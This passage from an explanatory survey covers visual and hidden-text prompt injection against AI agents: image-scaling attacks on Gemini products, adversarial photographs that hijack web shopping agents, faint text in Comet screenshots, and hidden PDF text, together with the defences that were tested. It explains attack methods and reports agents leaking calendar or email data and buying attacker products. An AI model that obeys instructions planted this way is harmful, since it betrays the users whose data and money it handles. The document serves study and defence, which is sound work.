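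Both defences also withstood adaptive attacks. Quiring and colleagues could always produce the target picture despite area averaging, but only by visibly overwriting the source, typically changing around half its pixels. The median filter blocked attacks until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels around each protected one, and changing even 20% left clear traces. The team attributes this unusual success to resizing being simple enough to analyse completely, unlike a neural network.

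These results have limits. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021), Yue Gao and colleagues attacked the resizer, its defence and the image classifier together, using only the classifier's decisions, and found most existing scaling defences ineffective. A defence that stops an attacker from substituting an arbitrary picture may still let through a smaller change computed to fool the model. The volunteers had to recognise whole objects, which is easier than noticing one altered digit. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports strong detection even when an attacker changes just a small part of the image, but it claims robustness to an adaptive attacker only for changes to the entire image.

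*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) judged these attacks easy to detect and defeat, and found only some platforms vulnerable by default. It concluded that knowing about the attacks was "much more than half the battle". Five years later, Trail of Bits found that major commercial products were still vulnerable.

### Hidden instructions in Google's products

Early image classifiers needed inputs of a fixed size. Many newer models do not, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. Trail of Bits made the target image a written instruction instead of a wolf, which turned the old attack into a prompt injection. It worked on these products:

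- Gemini CLI, an AI agent that people use from a command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's web console for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, which the researchers reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The researchers first sent test patterns to each product to identify its resizing method. For bicubic resizing, they chose a picture with large dark areas and brightened mainly the pixels that the method weights most heavily. Shrinking the picture turned the dark background red, which made the black letters hidden in it visible.

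The user had no good way to notice this. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio previewed the full-size upload, but the model received the reduced version, so the preview would have falsely reassured even a careful user.

In the most serious demonstration, the researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets software operate other applications, such as calendars and email. Zapier's default configuration marked the connection as trusted, so Gemini CLI ran every Zapier action without the user's confirmation. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking image, the model followed the instruction that appeared in the reduced copy, and Zapier sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

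### What the resizing did and what the permission did

The resizing hid the instruction from the person who uploaded the image. Without the resizing, the attacker would have needed one of the many other ways to get text past the user. Trail of Bits counts its attack as one of many prompt injections against coding agents. Faint text in a screenshot or a sentence on a long web page might also have worked.

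The trusted connection let Gemini CLI read the calendar and email its contents without asking the user. If it had asked, the user would have seen that request after only uploading a picture, though some users would probably have approved it out of habit. Trail of Bits did not test whether they would, and did not report how often the model followed the hidden text. The trusted setting would also have allowed a visible instruction to cause the same loss if the user did not read it in time. Requiring confirmation would have put a check on every route to the calendar, including those that fixing the resizer would have left open.

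Google seems to have reasoned in a similar way. AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a second-hand summary for investors, reports that Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user had to override safety settings first. Trail of Bits did use a default configuration, but it was Zapier's, so Google's position can still be true. However, a user who accepts the suggested setup for a new tool may not realise that it removes a safeguard from another program. Google's reply also does not address Vertex AI Studio, where Google's own interface showed the misleading preview.

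In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google was also tightening permissions in Gemini CLI's auto-approve mode, which had ignored the user's list of allowed tools and run every call. This setting is different from the one in the calendar case. The change limits what an injected instruction can do, but it does not help a user see what a reduced image contains.

### Limit the size, show the image, ask first

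Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. This removes the mismatch if the system passes the image on unchanged. It is less convenient for a firm whose suppliers send photographs of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, because they would have to shrink them first. A dishonest supplier could also still write an instruction in faint type. Where a limit still allows some shrinking, a lower limit at least reduces β and makes hidden changes easier to see.

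Trail of Bits says that a system that has to transform an image should always show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line and programming tools. Such a preview would have exposed the red and black text to anyone who looked. But the preview must be exact. Xiao and colleagues found that resizing by web browsers could change what their attack images showed, so a browser that rescales the preview might display a different image from the one the model receives.

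The firm that pays invoices automatically has nobody to check a preview, but its text guard can partly do this instead. An instruction that appears during resizing ends up in the transcript the guard reads, unless OCR runs on the full-size photograph while the model receives the reduced one, which would create a reading mismatch.

According to Trail of Bits, the strongest defense is to design the whole system to limit the harm from prompt injection. In particular, text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation does not depend on the resizing method or on detecting the attack, but it fails if users approve requests out of habit.

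Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable resizing method, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging. There is good evidence that averaging works against attacks that depend on aliasing, but newer attack images can work differently.

### Checking an image at several sizes

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to build written instructions into textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. They counted an image as successful if a model reported the text only after the image was reduced from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. The success rate averaged 58.75% across 300 images and four commercial models.

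Area averaging did not help in a separate test on another model, where the attack succeeded on 67% of images with it and 68% without. This is probably because the letters in these images are broad shapes under fine texture, and averaging keeps broad shapes. But the attack has a narrow range. Success fell to 18% at 128 by 128 pixels and to 7% at 224 by 224, and both sizes are far below the 1,000 by 750 of the invoice pipeline. Two web agents carried out actions related to the hidden instruction in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for baseline images. Success was judged by what models report, so a person might still make out the letters at full size.

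*Chameleon* (2025) reports a much higher success rate, 87 to 91%, for an attack that adjusts the image based on the model's replies and needs about 12 to 16 queries. It suggests comparing an image at several sizes as a possible defence. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this, ScaleGuard. It reads the image once at full size and nine times at reduced size, using three sizes and three resizing methods. It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the full-size one.

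ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector for one round of retraining. The new images were weaker, succeeding 42.5% of the time without a defence and 15% with ScaleGuard. But ScaleGuard caught only 27.5% of them, down from 40%, and a persistent attacker would keep retraining. Reading each image ten times also requires more computation, and the researchers did not measure the delay. Clean test images without much text are a weak guide to how many false alarms the invoice firm would see, because invoices normally have small print that is legible at one size and not at another.

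### The same problem in sound

Audio software resamples recordings in much the same way. A recording converted from 48,000 samples per second to 16,000 can represent only frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. Unless a filter removes higher frequencies first, a 15,000-hertz tone, which many older people cannot hear, becomes a clearly audible 1,000-hertz tone. A proper resampler includes that filter, which serves roughly the same purpose as averaging pixels when shrinking an image.

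The Gemini demonstrations are evidence about images only. Trail of Bits named voice AI as a subject for future work, and the abstract for *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) lists audio transformations among the steps that could carry a prompt injection but gives no results for them.

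## A web shopping agent: attacks on its image captioner

Much of the important information on a shopping page is in photographs. Some AI agents use a captioner, a model that describes an image in words, before the language model decides what to click. Wu and colleagues attacked these agents by making barely visible changes to one product photograph. They also measured how far the false description spread through the agent's other components, and the effect of adding components to check the agent's work.

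The study used VisualWebArena, a test environment with three working websites: a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. At each step, the agent's central language model, called the policy model, receives the user's request, the text of the page and a screenshot, and chooses an action such as clicking a link. In one common set-up, a captioner with published weights first describes the images on the page, and the agent adds these captions to the page text. GPT-4o, the study's main policy model, can process images itself, but developers still add captions because they improve the agent's performance.

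### Two hundred tasks with a dishonest seller

Wu and colleagues built VWA-Adv, a set of 200 tasks, by adding an attacker to tasks from VisualWebArena. They ran the best available agent on the original tasks and kept only those it completed. For each task, they then picked an image or piece of text that the agent had come across and gave the person who had posted it a goal that conflicted with the user's.

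Some of these goals are to make the agent get a colour, price, mileage or seller's name wrong. Others are to make it do something the user did not ask for, such as adding the attacker's item to the basket or posting a positive comment when the user wanted a negative one. A script checks the agent's answer or the state of the website, so a false caption counts as a success only if it changes what the agent does or answers.

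The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who may change one of his own images within the limit described earlier. The image fills less than 5% of the screenshot. In separate tests, he adds text to his listing instead.

Every run starts on the page with the attacker's content, which a real agent might never open. The attack success rates below therefore apply only to agents that have already loaded that page. A seller who had to wait for agents to find the page would have a lower success rate.

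### The agent as a graph

Wu and colleagues draw the agent as a graph to follow an attack through it. The nodes are the web page, the agent's components and an end point. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another means that the first node's output is an input to the second. In an agent with a captioner, one edge runs from the page to the captioner and another from the captioner to the policy model. A third runs directly from the page to the policy model, because the policy model receives the screenshot.

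Each edge e has a weight between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the attack is still present at that point:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from pₑ

Here c is the output passed along the edge, such as a caption, and pₑ is the distribution of these outputs after the earlier components have run, with or without an attack on them. E stands for the average. AdvIn(c), the adversarial influence of c, is the highest attack success rate that any later components could produce from c if the attacker does not attack them too. In the test environment, it is 1 if a policy model that followed the caption perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

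Suppose that 80% of the captions point the policy model towards the attacker's goal, and that the policy model follows half of those. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because the attack would succeed 80% of the time if the policy model followed every caption. The edge leaving the policy model carries actions, and only 40% of those lead to the attacker's goal, so its weight is 0.4. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 means that the policy model has halved the attack's influence.

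The weight of 0.8 does not depend on which policy model follows, so a developer can measure it once and reuse it when the policy model changes. It is a pessimistic number, to be used as an upper bound rather than a forecast. The bound assumes that the attacker has no other way to influence the agent. If a developer adds a component that takes the attacker's content as a direct input, that input has a weight of 1, and the attack's influence can increase again in later components.

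### From a false caption to a wrong action

The table gives the results for agents with GPT-4o as the policy model. "Adversarial captions" are those that would lead to the attacker's goal if the policy model followed them.

| What the attacker changed | Source of the captions | Adversarial captions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | – | – | 40% |
| Photograph, using the captioner's parameters | Open-weight captioner | 92% | 31% |
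| Photograph, using public CLIP models | GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| Photograph, using public CLIP models | No captions | – | 10% |

Wu and colleagues attacked the open-weight captioner with the white-box objective explained earlier, using text chosen by the attacker as the target. In 11 of 12 published examples, the captioner output exactly that text, even when it was a command several sentences long.

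In the invoice example, the misreading and the hidden instruction were separate attacks, but here the misreading produces the instruction. The photograph contains no writing, so a guard that searched it for text would find nothing. A guard that inspected the captions would be more likely to catch the attack, because captions don't usually contain commands, but it would probably let through a caption that only gave the wrong colour or price.

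GPT-4o acted on about a third of the adversarial captions (31 out of 92), even though it could also see the photograph in the screenshot, where it looked almost unchanged. That is a considerable reduction, but the seller's success rate is still not far below the 40% he could get by writing instructions into his listing. A changed photograph is also much harder to notice, and easier to explain away, than a paragraph of commands to an AI agent.

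The captioner attack succeeded in 67% of cases with GPT-4V, an older model. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize instructions from developers and users over text from untrusted sources, but they did not test this explanation. Across the models and set-ups they tried, which also included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, agents that did better on ordinary tasks tended to be easier to hijack. GPT-4o had the best combination of high performance and low attack success.

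These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 200 tasks on the closed models that firms use in 2026. Later studies have tested parts of the attack on other agents, with mixed results.

### Attacking a model through its public relatives

If GPT-4o writes the captions itself, or the agent uses none, the attacker has no parameters to work with. Wu and colleagues then used the transfer attack mentioned earlier, computed on four public versions of CLIP. Each version has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is higher the better the picture fits the sentence. The attacker solves

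maximise Σᵢ [cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, z describes what the attacker wants the model to see, and z⁻ describes something it should stop seeing. If a seller wants a black phone to pass for a white one, z is a description of a white phone and z⁻ of a black one. The sum rewards a perturbation that works on all four models at once. A perturbation computed on one model may exploit a quirk of that model, while one that works on four has a better chance with a fifth.

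Wu and colleagues tested how much each part of their attack contributes by having GPT-4V caption the altered images. With the complete method, 71% of the captions were equivalent to the target. The rate fell to 46% without the negative description z⁻, and to between 9% and 31% with only one CLIP model, depending on the model.

Computing the perturbation at a low resolution also helped. A higher resolution gives the attacker more values to adjust, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation then fits the CLIP models too closely to work on other models. The resolution at which GPT-4V later received the image made little difference, so resizing an upload is not a reliable defence against this attack.

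The perturbation is much less effective when the policy model receives the photograph only as part of a screenshot. To find out why, Wu and colleagues put one altered and three ordinary pictures on a blank page and asked the model to pick the one that matched the false description. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was small, the page was large, and text beside the picture correctly described the original. It succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was twice as wide, the page was a quarter as wide, and there was no such text. Phone apps, where one product may fill much of the screen, could therefore be more exposed than desktop pages. Correct text offers limited protection in a real shop because the seller writes the listing and can leave out words that contradict the false description.

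*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) also found that a perturbation transfers better if the attacker computes it on more than one model. In the test, a user sets a price limit or asks for the cheapest item, and the screenshot shows a cheap product and an expensive one. The attacker alters the photograph of the expensive product, partly by pushing its features towards those of low-cost goods. GPT-4o chose the expensive product in 13% of 200 scenarios when the perturbations were computed on one open model, and in 41% when they were computed on a group of models. The group attack reached 39% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without an attack, each model chose the expensive product in 2% of scenarios.

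These rates are well above the 10% that Wu and colleagues measured without captions, but the setting favours the attacker because the model makes a single choice between two products and the attacker knows the screenshot's layout in advance. Still, the models often chose the more expensive product even though the price was legible on the screen throughout.

Another way to strengthen the transfer is to target a picture instead of a sentence. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw a scene representing the malicious instruction, then altered a harmless image to bring its features closer to those of the drawing. They report attack success rates at least 26.4% higher than earlier injection methods. However, their attacker also rewrites the user's command and plants instructions in the agent's documents,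 which a seller with one photograph cannot do.

### A checker with the same captions

Developers often add a component that reviews the policy model's actions. Wu and colleagues tested two types. An evaluator examines the whole run after it ends and decides whether the agent has done what the user wanted. If it has not, the evaluator writes a comment, called a reflection, and the policy model tries once more. A value function works during the run. The policy model proposes up to three actions, the value function scores them, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

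In these tests, the policy model was GPT-4o with the open-weight captioner. The researchers gave a component the false caption to simulate an attack on it, and a clean caption otherwise. Without a checker, the attack succeeded 31% of the time.

| Checker | Only the policy model attacked | Both attacked | Only the checker attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

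(The paper also gives relative changes, but the figures in its abstract and its introduction differ.)

The policy model reached the attacker's goal on 31% of first attempts, but the untouched evaluator rejected many of these runs and accepted hijacked runs on only 18% of tasks. Second attempts added 7 points, for a total of 25%. When the evaluator also received the false caption, it accepted hijacked runs on 21% of tasks. It also rejected more runs that had gone correctly, which gave the attacker another chance on the second attempt, and in 6% of cases its reflection pointed the policy model towards the attacker's goal.

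The value function failed for a similar reason. The proposed actions include some to which the policy model assigns a low probability, and one of these may be the action the attacker wants. A value function that receives a false caption may then give that action the highest score. An attack could therefore succeed 8% of the time even when the policy model received only clean captions.

With 200 tasks, a change from 31% to 25% is about a dozen tasks, so the direction of these effects matters more than their exact size. The column with both components attacked is the one to expect in practice, because if the policy model and the checker share a captioner, the seller can deceive both with the same photograph. To protect the checker, the developer has to give it information that the seller cannot influence, such as the purchase order in the invoice example.

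### Pages that change between visits

A seller does not know where on the page their photograph will appear or which products will surround it. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built copies of six websites and filled them with a changing selection of real products and posts. They tested four open models that read whole screenshots. An attack modelled on Wu and colleagues' method, which computes the perturbation for the image alone, succeeded only 4 to 6% of the time on average.

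Zhang and colleagues then computed perturbations over many simulated pages and added a term that draws the model's attention to the altered image. This raised the average to between 17% and 50%, depending on the model. The attacker needed the model's parameters and could change each colour value about twice as much as in Wu and colleagues' tests. None of the perturbations transferred between LLaVA and the three models based on Qwen2-VL.

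A changing page should matter less when a captioner processes each product image as a separate file, because the caption would be the same wherever the image appeared. But the captioner attack succeeded much less often in the closest thing to a replication, *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reran it on VisualWebArena's shop with an open captioner, BLIP-2, and an open policy model, CogVLM. The agent clicked on the attacker's product in 8.9% of cases in one configuration and 9.3% in another, compared with 31% in the original.

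Han and colleagues attribute these low rates to the attack targeting a piece of text inside the agent rather than the action in the browser. They counted only clicks that the browser carried out, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because Wu and colleagues also judged success by the agent's final answer or the final state of the website. The policy model and the goals also differed. CogVLM may have been worse at following the long instructions in the false captions, which would fit the earlier finding that more capable agents tended to be easier to hijack.

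Their own attack, WebMirage, targets the model's answer directly instead of the caption. An agent's software usually extracts a short command from the answer, such as a click on item 3, and discards the rest. WebMirage analyses that software to find which words determine the command, then computes a perturbation that makes only those words likely. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10. The calculation also covers many arrangements of the page, because the attacker's product may be item 3 on one visit and item 5 on the next.

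WebMirage made agents click on the attacker's product in 91.9% of cases on average. With SeeAct, an agent for real websites, 87% of runs ended with the agent buying the product, booking the room or choosing the provider. These are worst-case figures for open systems, because the attacker has the agent's code and the model's parameters while preparing the image. Images prepared on one model still worked more than 80% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on models from different families.

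### Defences, and what they cost

Wu and colleagues tried several defences on the GPT-4o agent with the open-weight captioner, where the attack success rate was 31%. They first marked off untrusted content in the prompt and told the policy model to ignore instructions in it, and to rely on the image whenever a description disagreed with it. This did not help, and neither did a stricter version that told the model to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction.

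Next, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the policy model received it, which lowered the rate to 27.5%. Paraphrasing can disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase preserves any false price or command in the text.

Re-captioning worked much better. GPT-4o described each image separately, and its description replaced the existing caption if the two disagreed. The attack success rate fell almost to zero because the attacker had computed the perturbation for the open-weight captioner, and it had little effect on GPT-4o. Re-captioning is expensive because every image needs a separate model call, and 70% of the pages in the tests had more than ten images.

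The check also gives the attacker a new target. In an earlier test where GPT-4o wrote the captions, the CLIP attack made 38% of them adversarial. Using the same edge weight here, an attacker who targets the check can succeed at most 38% of the time. GPT-4o acted on only half of the adversarial captions in that test, so the actual rate might be nearer 19%, but Wu and colleagues did not run the attack against the complete defence.

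Newer models may not be better at describing altered images. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested a transfer attack on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They covered parts of an image to see how an open model's description changed, then concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected it most. In the attack's best case, 93% of the altered images made the target model describe the attacker's chosen scene, although the attacker had never queried that model. The study did not test agents, so it does not show how often an agent would act on these descriptions. But re-captioning relies on such descriptions, and these results give no reason to assume that the 38% ceiling has come down.

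Comparing captions also misses attacks that don't change the captions. When Han and colleagues used such a check against WebMirage, the attack success rate fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%. Adding strong random noise to every product image reduced it to 45.7%, but then the agents completed only 58.5% of the tasks they had managed before. Giving each item on the page a random label was the most effective measure, reducing attack success from 93.8% to 11.7% in one group of tasks. It was useless in practice, because the agents could no longer handle the labels and their accuracy fell to 15.9%.

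The most promising result comes from Qian and Kang, who combined image encoders hardened against perturbations with a verification step before the agent acts. This reduced the success rate of their price attack from around 80% on open agents to below 10%, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat on unaltered pages. The hardened encoders alone gave only partial protection.

An attacker who can do more than upload a photograph may not need a perturbation. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested visible pop-ups with ordinary wording, such as a request to sign in again. The attacker needs an advertising slot or some other way to place the pop-up on the page. The attacker also knows how the defence works and uses a language model to rewrite the pop-up for up to ten rounds, based on the defence's responses. On average, about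 92% of attacks led the agent to complete a harmful action, such as entering login details or downloading a file. This average covers 10 defence set-ups for agents that use only screenshots and 11 for agents that also use the page's code.

The benchmark excludes pixel perturbations, so it does not test the same defences against altered photographs. Its pop-ups exploit a simpler weakness, which is that the button's link address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. A guard that inspects only the screenshot therefore cannot see that the link is suspicious.

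## AI browsers and PDF readers: text that machines read and people do not see

A component can carry an attack even when it reads everything correctly, unlike the shopping agent's captioner, which described photographs wrongly. This can happen when the component picks up text that the user cannot see, such as the pale grey line in the margin of the merchant's invoice. Researchers have used similar text against browsers with built-in AI assistants, and a PDF file can contain hidden text without any image.

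### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that answers questions about screenshots the user takes and can also operate the browser. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib showed how an attacker could exploit this combination. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

In a demonstration against the AI browser Comet, instructions were written into an image on a web page in faint light blue on a yellow background, where a person would hardly notice them. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The model then followed the instructions, using the browser's tools. According to software developer Simon Willison's note *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, the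 user had only asked who the author was. The instructions sent the assistant to the user's Perplexity account page to find their email address, and then to an outside website with that address in the link.

Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR to extract the text, but they could not confirm it because the browser's code is not public. If it did, possible fixes include having a text guard inspect the transcript or having the OCR component skip text too faint for people to read. If Comet instead used a natively multimodal model, a guard would have to inspect the image itself.

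The assistant works inside a browser where the user may be logged in to many sites. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another, but this policy does not stop an assistant from opening the second site itself with the user's login. Chaikin and Sahib name banks, healthcare providers, company systems, email and cloud storage as places an injected instruction could reach, though their screenshot demonstration targeted only an email address.

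Attacks could also use visible text. Another AI browser, Fellou, resisted some hidden instructions but followed instructions in the visible text of web pages. Asking it to go to the attacker's page was enough to make it open Gmail and leak the user's private data.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the Comet flaw on 1 October 2025, gave notice the next day that they would publish, and released the details on 21 October. Willison wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed anything. On 22 October, Perplexity's security team responded that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", in a post quoted in PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The company's head of communications said that a flaw had been fixed, but was referring to the one Chaikin and Sahib had disclosed in August in *Agentic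 Browser Security*. According to PPC Land, Perplexity did not say publicly which flaws it had fixed.

Perplexity had some warning of the risk before it launched Comet, because it had hired Trail of Bits to test the assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from users' Gmail accounts.

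### How far browser makers think they can solve it

OpenAI launched its AI browser, Atlas, on the day Brave published the Comet details. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that OpenAI later wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to disappear completely, and compared it to scams and social engineering. OpenAI also acknowledged that letting the browser act for the user increases the risk. It has trained a model to search for new attacks before outsiders find them, and it promised to identify and block attack campaigns quickly. Willison liked this promise because OpenAI can monitor all its users for new patterns, but blocking a campaign comes too late for the first people it hits.

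When Anthropic released a browser extension for its model Claude in August 2025, it reported that attacks in 123 test cases succeeded 23.6% of the time without safety measures and 11.2% with them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) is more pessimistic than the makers. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, he blames the models' inability to separate commands from data, as David C does, and argues that blocking such attacks as a class would take new fundamental science.

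*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Perplexity and two universities, has since measured how much attackers gain by revising failed injections. The researchers collected injections from real web pages that a browser agent had visited and tried them on agents built on seven models. Unchanged, the injections achieved the attacker's goal in only 0.5 to 4% of 1,024 tasks. When other models rewrote each failed injection, for up to 64 attempts in all, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

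Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, were harder than attacks on the agent's answer, and succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the model, but a low rate for known injections is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who can keep trying.

Attackers on the open web do not yet seem so persistent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned billions of pages and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Many of the non-malicious injections were pranks or harmless guidance for AI agents. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

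Tests by outside firms suggest that an AI browser's security depends partly on its maker's effort. The security firm LayerX got six AI browsers and extensions to leak sensitive data by presenting the task as a game. According to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026), OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried a fix that LayerX judged unsuccessful, and Perplexity closed the report without a fix. The other three makers did not reply.

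Zenity, another security firm, found more than 20 problems in products from five makers and rated Atlas the best protected. But Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that hidden instructions on a web page made Atlas message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. Both firms sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in finding such problems.

Even without a complete solution, Perplexity could fix two design faults in Comet without any new science. Comet mixed text from a picture with the user's question, and it gave the assistant access to the account page when the user had only asked about a picture. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping AI browsing separate from ordinary browsing and letting the assistant open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas,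 but he is not a neutral judge of Brave's influence.

### Two quizzes with the same printed page

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested hidden text in PDF files with two versions of a school algebra quiz. The printed page was the same in both, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second file also contained hidden text, including, as a sixth problem, a quadratic equation with solutions 3 and 8. He gave each file to the AI assistants Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

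Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly when it was in the file, and neither added a sixth problem to the ordinary quiz. Claude wrote that the problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI systems as content rather than instructions, but it still solved the extra problem. The hidden text also asked for a cryptographic signature and the assistant's model and version, and neither assistant visibly complied.

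Solving the problem was arguably reasonable, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both assistants disclosed what they had done. Howard is concerned that untrusted content expanded the task. In the invoice pipeline, the equivalent would be a hidden line item that raises the total. The language model might detect something strange, but the payment order has no field for reporting it.

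Howard ran each assistant once with each version, which is too few runs to estimate how often this happens. He also could not control how the assistants processed the PDF.

### Comparing the stored text with the visible page

A typical PDF stores instructions that specify which characters to draw on a page, where to draw them, and in what font, size and colour. A viewer follows these instructions to produce the rendered page, the image that a person reads. A text extractor only collects the characters, so it may include some that are white on white, too small to read, covered by a picture or beyond the edge of the page. The extracted text does not show that these characters were hidden.

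Two tools can also extract different text from the same file. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) notes that the common tool pdftotext ignores some kinds of hidden text that ChatGPT reads. A guard that relies on pdftotext would never receive that text.

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, compares the two readings of a document in three steps:

1. It extracts the stored text and marks passages that resemble instructions to a language model, by comparing them with a list of typical phrases.
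2. It renders the part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear, and runs OCR on that image.
3. It lists the words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR output, and raises an alarm if any of them belong to the suspicious passage.

A document that openly quotes such instructions, like a paper about prompt injection, passes because its quotations are visible. Detection does not require knowing how an attacker hid the text. The tool detected the hidden instructions in all 26 test documents, which covered nine kinds of hiding. On a collection of 3,402 papers, CVs, theses and other documents, Murray reports a false alarm rate of about 0.092%. He also found real cases, including research papers with instructions to AI reviewers and CVs with instructions to recommend the candidate.

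The comparison works only if the OCR component misses what a person would miss. Tesseract can recognise text that differs from its white background by a single brightness level, which no person would see. PhantomLint would otherwise count that text as visible, so it blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. The same step might have removed the faint writing from the Comet screenshot, but Murray did not test screenshots.

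PhantomLint would probably have missed the sixth algebra problem, because its default phrases concern reviews, job candidates and ignoring earlier instructions. Without the phrase list, its comparison would catch the problem, as well as a hidden item line on an invoice, but it would also flag harmless differences such as ordinary OCR errors. The comparison does not work on the merchant's photograph or a screenshot, because neither has stored text to compare.

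A guard can also check the PDF itself for suspicious drawing instructions. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) provides a test set of 29,322 generated files for this purpose. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for prompt injections, received only the extracted text and caught 25% of the injected files. A detector that used both the text and features of the PDF, such as white or off-page characters, caught 971 of 973 injected files but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones (4%).

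This comparison probably exaggerates how much the PDF features contribute, because the researchers trained their detector on files from the same generator as the test files but used PromptGuard without retraining it. Detectors that used only the PDF's structure did much worse than the combined one. When messages were hidden as acrostics, the combined detector rated the injected file more suspicious than its harmless twin only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study did not cover scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector.

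An attacker can also show a person dangerous text that the machine does not read. For *Poisoned Typeface*, Paz built a web page whose code contained harmless fan fiction. A custom font displayed this as different words, which urged the user to take steps that would give an attacker control of the computer. In December 2025, Paz asked 11 assistants that read only the page's code whether the page was safe, and none found the danger. Paz, who works for LayerX, says every maker except Microsoft considered the problem out of scope because it relied on deceiving the user.

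PhantomLint would not help here, because it starts from suspicious words in the stored text. A tool that compared the stored and displayed text in both directions would find that the page displays words its code does not contain.

### When the guard has its own OCR

A builder can extend the guard to images by adding an OCR component and having the guard classify the extracted text. This can stop the merchant's grey line if the OCR component reads everything the language model reads. But the OCR component may fail on distorted or unusual lettering that the model can still read. The two may also read different text if they receive the image at different sizes, because some text appears only after resizing.

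DeepKeep (2026), a vendor that sells protection against such attacks, claims to have shown this with an attack it calls InkJect. It says that skewing the text in an image defeated OCR-based scanners, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic still read and followed the instructions. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. DeepKeep does not give success rates or name the scanners in its announcement, and independent checks of its claims are hard to find.

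NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* also describes OCR guards as "becoming ineffective" against models that process images directly. The company's security testers used picture puzzles with no writing in them, which a model deciphered and turned into commands. Better OCR would not help against these puzzles, and NVIDIA recommends checking the model's actions before it carries them out. The examples show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

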